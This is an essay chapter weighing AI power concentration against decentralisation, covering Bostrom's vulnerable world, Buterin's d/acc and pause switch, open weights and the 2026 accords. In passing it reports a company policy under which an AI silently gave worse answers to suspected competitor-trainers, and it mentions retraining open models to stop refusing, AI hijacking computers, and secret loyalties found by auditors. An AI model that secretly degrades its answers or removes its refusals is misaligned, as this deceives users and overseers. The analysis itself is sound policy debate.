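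A determined leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to power. Davidson and colleagues reply that removing some of them would require other people's agreement, and that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity appeared. They add that powerful people have good reason to support the safeguards while nobody knows who would benefit from breaking them. This last argument is strongest early on, before a president controls the only advanced AI project or a company head expects to finish first. Either would already have a fair idea of who would benefit.

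For this reason, Davidson and colleagues generally oppose merging AI development into one national project, even though a single project might be safer from foreign spies and under less pressure to rush. They want to share AI's planning and persuasion skills with the public wherever possible, so that a leader's opponents have advisers as good as his. They would release powerful hacking tools more slowly, after defenders had used them to repair the most important systems, because attackers could use them too.

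## 2019–2026: decentralisation as a policy and its dangers

The case for a slow release of hacking tools shows why decentralisation is a difficult remedy. If many people have a powerful technology, nobody can rule the world by monopolising it, but more people can use it to do harm. Governments and companies greatly influence how AI spreads, though they cannot fully control it. People who mainly fear a dictator urge them to share AI, while those who mainly fear a massacre urge them to keep it in a few hands.

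### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom made the best-known argument that wide dispersal could be fatal. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one through luck rather than care.

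His main example is an atomic bomb that anyone could make with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If the easy bomb had been possible, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep it secret. But he could not have persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. If a government had banned nuclear physics, unemployed physicists would have tried to guess the reason, and foreign scientists would have made the discovery themselves. Leaks and independent discovery, which reassure people who fear a world ruler, would have made the bomb available to everyone.

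Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, some discovery will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes fundamentally. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People also have very different motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

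The chance that someone misuses a technology rises with the number of people who have access to it. If each of n independent holders has a yearly chance p of misusing it, the chance of at least one misuse in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table uses an assumed p of 0.1%.

| Holders | Chance of misuse in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
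| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.99% |

If each of 1,000 holders had a 0.1% chance of misusing the technology in a given year, there would still be about one misuse a year on average. To bring the yearly risk of any misuse down to 1%, each holder's chance would have to fall to about one in 100,000. Software that anyone can download could have far more than 1,000 holders.

The danger of decentralisation depends on how much harm one misuse can do. Bostrom imagines a world in which a team of five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen able to kill billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

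Bostrom guesses that halving the number of would-be mass murderers would cut the risk of catastrophe by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many of them a catastrophe would take. Halving prevents a catastrophe only if the number needed lies between the new number of attackers and the old one. If the number needed could be anything from one to 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, the chance of that is about 6%.

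Bostrom concludes that a general defence would need policing good enough to stop almost any individual and a global authority strong enough to restrain states. He illustrates the policing with an imagined "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone has to wear. AI would analyse the recordings and alert human officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that this would cost $140 a person a year, less than 1% of world GDP. The system would have to exist before it was needed, because the warning might come only hours or days ahead.

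Bostrom adds the global authority because policing individuals would not stop governments, which might discover a weapon that rewards whoever attacks first. For the purposes of the hypothesis, he notes, a single superpower could fill this role if it were dominant enough to impose controls on everyone else. The remedy for one catastrophe could therefore be the seizure of global power that others want to prevent. Bostrom recognises that a harmful ideology or interest group could capture a world government and never allow an alternative, but he does not say whether the protection would be worth that risk.

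### Whether the controller is the greater danger

Critics reply that defensive technology spreads too. In the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, the essayist argues that very good vaccines or protective equipment could stop a man-made plague without any surveillance. One reader answers that if they could, the plague would not be a black ball in Bostrom's sense. That is correct, but the hypothesis then depends on whether any black balls exist. Another reader objects, more convincingly, that inventing a defence is different from deploying it. A defender has to protect people everywhere, all the time, against an attacker who may need to release a virus only once.

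The essayist thinks the relative cost of attack and defence decides the outcome, so a virus costing $5 per infection might call for a vaccine at $1 a dose. This comparison suits a poison better than a contagious disease, since a virus spreads from person to person at no further cost to the attacker. But governments could easily afford to spend more than the attacker. A dollar for everyone on Earth is about $8 billion, a tiny fraction of what Covid cost. The harder problem is making and distributing the doses before the virus arrives.

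Imperfect defences still help a great deal. If they stop 99% of attempts, the yearly risk from the 1,000 holders in the table falls from 63% to 1%. The cumulative risk then takes a century to reach 63%, which gives people about a hundred years to find better defences.

As a rough comparison using the same numbers, the world is safer with a single controller than with the 1,000 holders and their defences only if the controller's chance of abusing the technology is below 1% a year. Nobody knows the true figure, but there is reason to fear that it would be well above an ordinary holder's 0.1%, because a person with the power to rule everyone has more to gain from abusing it, and the position would attract people who want to. The harm may also last longer, since the subjects of a world dictatorship might never get free, whereas people can rebuild after a massacre unless it kills everyone.

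Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, thinks supporters of central control forget that the risk often comes from the centre. His example in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. He adds that government-funded research may have started the pandemic, though nobody has established this. He makes a stronger point about armed forces, which he considers the most likely creators of a disastrous superintelligence and which governments usually exempt from safety rules.

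Surveillance might also create some of the attackers it is meant to catch. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule radicalises a significant share of the people who would destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards kill her father and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is poor evidence for how often this happens. To defeat Bostrom's argument, the effect would also have to be very large, because surveillance that stopped 90% of attackers would reduce attacks unless it made attackers ten times as numerous. But the possibility is a good reason to count resentment against surveillance.

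Ćirković also suggests mapping possible technologies in advance, so that researchers can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. But attackers could use the map too. The physicist Michael Nielsen sees the same problem with warnings. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he suspects that early alarm about AI inspired some of the people who founded the leading AI companies.

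Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's vulnerable world with a friendly one, in which it is extremely unlikely that any discovery will make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable. He used to assume we live in a friendly world but now doubts it. To show how a danger could stay hidden, he imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium. Ordinary fires cannot burn there, so its inhabitants might think fire is impossible. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, and once the inhabitants understood enough chemistry, one of them could set the planet alight.

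He also points out that physics alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a world is. Whether a virus can cause a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems. This strengthens the case for defence, since people may be able to make their world less vulnerable before they know whether it contains a black ball.

### Buterin's defensive technology

Buterin proposed d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, in a 2023 essay. He wants inventors to work faster, but mainly on technology that protects people more than it helps attackers and that does not require a central authority. He began with defences against physical attack, disease, hacking and misinformation.

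Buterin thinks the two parts of the programme are inseparable. Where attack is easy, people live in constant danger until someone powerful offers to protect them, and the protector may then rule permanently. He therefore criticises people who want to decentralise AI but neglect defence. If he is right, giving everyone dangerous tools could lead to the dictatorship that decentralisation was supposed to prevent.

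His example is a pandemic in 2042. Sewage monitoring finds new diseases early, filters clean the air in most buildings, and people carry pocket virus testers. Most people choose to wear a mask or stay at home when a tester detects the virus. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others, and filters reduce this to 1.5. If 60% of infected people then take precautions that prevent 80% of the infections they would have caused, the average falls to 1.5 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2), or 0.78. Because each case leads to fewer than one new case on average, the outbreak dies out even though 40% of infected people take no precautions.

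Such technology would mainly make it harder to turn a lead into global control. An actor with superhuman AI would gain less from it if computers were hard to hack and populations were hard to infect or deceive. But secure computers would protect a dictator's files as well as a dissident's, and missile interceptors show that defence does not always favour the weaker side.

Someone also has to pay for defensive technology. Clean air and secure software benefit people who did not buy them, so companies supply too little of both. Nielsen thinks neither Bostrom nor Buterin has solved this problem, and suggests considering a tax on dangerous AI. According to 80,000 Hours, Buterin's essay inspired the company Entrepreneur First to start a programme for founders of defensive businesses, but some of the most useful defences may never make a profit.

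One remedy Buterin favours is quadratic funding, in which a common fund tops up private donations so that projects with many supporters get most of the money. In its basic form, the total a project receives is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A project with a hundred donations of $1 would receive $10,000, while a project with one donation of $100 would receive only $100. Buterin concedes that quadratic funding can become a popularity contest, which is a serious weakness when the best defence is software that few people notice.

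Critics who worry about AI safety told him that if AI reached human level in three years and became superintelligent three years after that, there wouldn't be time to rebuild the world's defences. His 2025 essay therefore added ways to slow down dangerous AI.

One measure is legal liability for harm, which could fall on the people who use AI and on the companies that supply or develop it. Buterin also suggests making owners of computers liable if an AI hijacks their machines to cause a catastrophe. This would give owners such as hospitals and power companies a reason to improve their security. Liability would not restrain armed forces, because they are hard to sue.

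Buterin's stronger measure is meant to make it possible to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency, by pausing AI hardware. Large AI computers would contain a chip that lets them keep running only if three international bodies, at least one of them non-military, all sign an approval each week. The approval would cover every machine or none, so nobody could secretly exempt an army.

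This switch is highly centralised, even though the proposal comes from a supporter of decentralisation. All three bodies must sign for the machines to keep running. Suppose an actor who wants to dominate the world has an independent 10% chance of controlling each body. The chance that the actor controls all three, and can keep the machines running when they ought to stop, is only 0.1%. But the chance that the actor controls at least one, and can threaten to shut down AI everywhere, is 27%. If two signatures were enough, the actor would need at least two bodies for either purpose, and the chance of controlling them would be 2.8%.

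Cheating would be even more dangerous. If a pause cut everyone else's computing power by 99%, a state that had secretly kept 1% of the world's AI chips running would have about half of what remained. The button therefore needs good inspections. Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, since a task that now needs a supercomputer may run on a laptop in five years.

### Open weights and open research

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, became the most powerful advocate of open-weight models. In a 2024 letter he argued that publishing them keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, and that wide use would be safer because large institutions with plenty of computing power could check smaller bad actors. The second argument works well against fraud or hacking, where defenders can run more copies of the same model, but less well against a pathogen, because more computing power does not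 make people immune.

Zuckerberg wrote in 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it published as AI approached superintelligence. In August 2026, according to the Hindustan Times, Meta released another open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, while he urged the US government to lower barriers to such models. But Meta could decide not to publish its next model, so a company's voluntary releases are a weak guarantee against concentrated power.

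Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, wants a guarantee that depends less on companies. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he complains that the leading developers now decide who may do advanced research. His example is an Anthropic policy under which its AI could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected, but Konwinski thinks the company should never have assumed the decision was its own.

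He asks for openness within limits. He proposes a research commons, in which scientists from many institutions would share enough computing power and funding to work on the most advanced AI without joining a company. He argues that more outsiders would then find mistakes, as they do in medicine and aviation. He admits that the commons could not match the richest companies' budgets, but hopes it would find ideas they overlook. It would probably spread knowledge more than power, since those companies could use its published ideas on far more chips.

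He takes the early internet as his model because its designers kept the basic protocols open and whole industries grew on them. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) notes that the companies that benefited most from the open internet later built closed services on it and came to dominate their markets. Open protocols therefore helped new companies to start but did not stop a few of them from becoming extremely powerful.

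Something similar may be happening with AI. Brookings cites research finding that closed models account for about 80% of use and 96% of revenue, although open models are often cheaper and nearly as good. Customers build their products around one supplier's system and then find it expensive to switch. *All Watched Over* (2026) adds that AI systems keep getting bigger and moving into larger data centres, whereas computers in the 1970s were getting smaller and spreading out.

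Open weights protect people against being cut off. A political party, a newspaper or a small country can run an open model even if a company or government refuses to serve it, and nobody else can switch that model off. But a developer who discovers a dangerous ability after publication cannot withdraw the model. People can also retrain an open model to stop refusing harmful requests, for much less than it cost to build.

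In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to collect evidence about the risks of open weights and be ready to act, but not to restrict them yet. That is sensible, provided someone collects the evidence before each release and not just after. Open models currently lag several months behind closed ones, which gives defenders some time that they could use to prepare for models with strong hacking or biological skills. For most other models, the benefit of having many independent users seems to outweigh the danger.

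### Between one controller and thousands

One of many options between a single controller and free access for everyone is to have several competing developers under common rules. If each of five developers has a 0.1% chance of misusing a technology in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 0.5%, compared with 63% for a thousand developers. Each of the five would also have four rivals that could resist it. The rules would have to stop the developers from neglecting safety as they race each other.

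Such rules can also protect established companies. A company spending $10 billion on AI can easily afford a $20 million safety test, but a company with $10 million cannot. If established companies help write the tests, they may make them more expensive than safety requires. Governments could reduce this problem by paying for the tests, or by applying them only to systems above a certain level of ability.

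Several states could instead share control of one project. That would end the race between them, but the result would depend on who could give the project orders. One precedent is Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. The American member began with 61% of the votes. Important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member had, so the Americans could not make them alone. But the other members together had only 39%, so they could not make them without American consent. This arrangement was good enough for satellites, but in a project to build superintelligence, the country with the data centres on its territory could also ignore the vote and use soldiers to take control.

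Outside auditors are a more modest remedy. They could discover that an AI system has a secret loyalty, or that a company has an unusually powerful model it has not disclosed. They would need access to the company's records and the right to report what they find even if the company objects. An auditor whom the company chooses, pays and can silence may do harm by making everyone else less watchful.

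Alex Chalmers suggests dividing authority over how people use AI. In Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, he criticises activists who want to replace large AI companies with small models controlled by local communities. He asks who would count as the community, who would pay for its computers, and who would settle disputes with its neighbours. He also suspects that a small group of activists and professionals would dominate the community's meetings.

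His alternative draws on Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how people share fisheries, forests and irrigation water. She found that successful arrangements often have several layers. Farmers around Valencia in Spain, for example, divide the water from each canal among themselves, and a court at least five centuries old settles disputes between canals. Chalmers similarly wants doctors' associations to judge medical AI and states to handle problems such as keeping model weights secure. Insurers could charge more for unsafe systems, and public buyers could refuse them. Belshaw, in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, calls this approach "bounded decentralisation".

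This approach has the advantage Hayek saw in markets. Cancer doctors learn what an AI system does well by using it, and no central regulator could know this beforehand. But a reader of the essay points out that people in a profession may call AI unsafe because it threatens their jobs. Ostrom's farmers wanted to preserve the water they used, whereas taxi drivers have no interest in preserving self-driving cars. A more basic limit, which Cosmos Institute concedes, is that none of this changes who builds the most powerful models. Even if a medical association refused to approve a company's product, a president could still use that company's AI to run an army.

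Each remedy hinders a would-be ruler at a different point and brings a danger of its own.

| Remedy | Condition it mainly blocks | Danger it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing model weights | Gaining a lead | Anyone can misuse the model, and nobody can withdraw it |
| Open research commons | Gaining a lead | Companies with more chips benefit most from its ideas |
| Defensive technology | Turning a lead into control | Some defences protect an aggressor from retaliation |
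| Worldwide surveillance and a global authority | Gaining a lead, for everyone except the authority | The authority could rule the world permanently |
| Hardware pause button | Gaining a lead | One captured body could shut down AI, and a cheater could pull ahead |
| Several developers under common rules | Gaining a lead | The developers could become a cartel |
| One shared project | Gaining a lead, for any single member | Whoever captures the project has no rival |
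| Outside auditors | Turning a lead into control | Weak audits give false reassurance |
| Layered institutions | Turning a lead into control and keeping it | Professions could block useful AI to protect themselves |

Most of these remedies are meant to stop anyone from getting ahead, and few would help much against a ruler who already had control.

### Pacing the frontier, 2026

In September 2026 the leading companies and governments began to try some of these ideas. On 12 September Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. But Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary,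 ETV Bharat reported.

The evaluators would disperse power a little, because people outside the company would learn what it could do. An agreement about pace is harder to judge. Economists call a group of competitors who agree to produce less a cartel, and American antitrust law generally forbids such agreements. The companies would therefore probably need the government's permission, which would give the government more influence over them.

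Whether such an agreement concentrated power would depend on whom it restrained. China lags the leading American companies by seven months on average. If those companies stopped for that long and everyone else continued at the same speed, most of their lead would disappear. That would disperse power, which is one reason the companies might not keep to the agreement. They could protect their lead by persuading governments to slow their followers too, through licences or tighter limits on chips. The world might then be safer from misuse, but the same few companies would stay ahead.

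On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It is currently too weak to create a cartel or stop a determined company head. It also does not restrain the president, who said he would choose someone to oversee it. If the overseer later gained real authority over all six companies, the accord would make it harder for any of their leaders to seize power and easier for a president to do so. An auditor who also reported to Congress and the courts would reduce that danger.

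The United States and China had announced a dialogue on AI a few days earlier, after Trump and Xi met. According to Axios, they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and planned another exchange by November. Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But it takes no power from either government, and neither learns from it how close the other is to a decisive advantage.

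A later agreement to limit advanced AI would need inspections, and the two countries might also want to stop others from building what they had given up or kept for themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did something similar for nuclear weapons. It recognised five nuclear powers, barred its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons, and in return asked the five to negotiate disarmament. The five still have their weapons, but only four other countries have them today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. A comparable treaty on AI might prevent one actor from ruling the world and also stop dangerous AI from spreading to a thousand holders. However, countries without advanced AI would have to rely on the two governments continuing to distrust each other.
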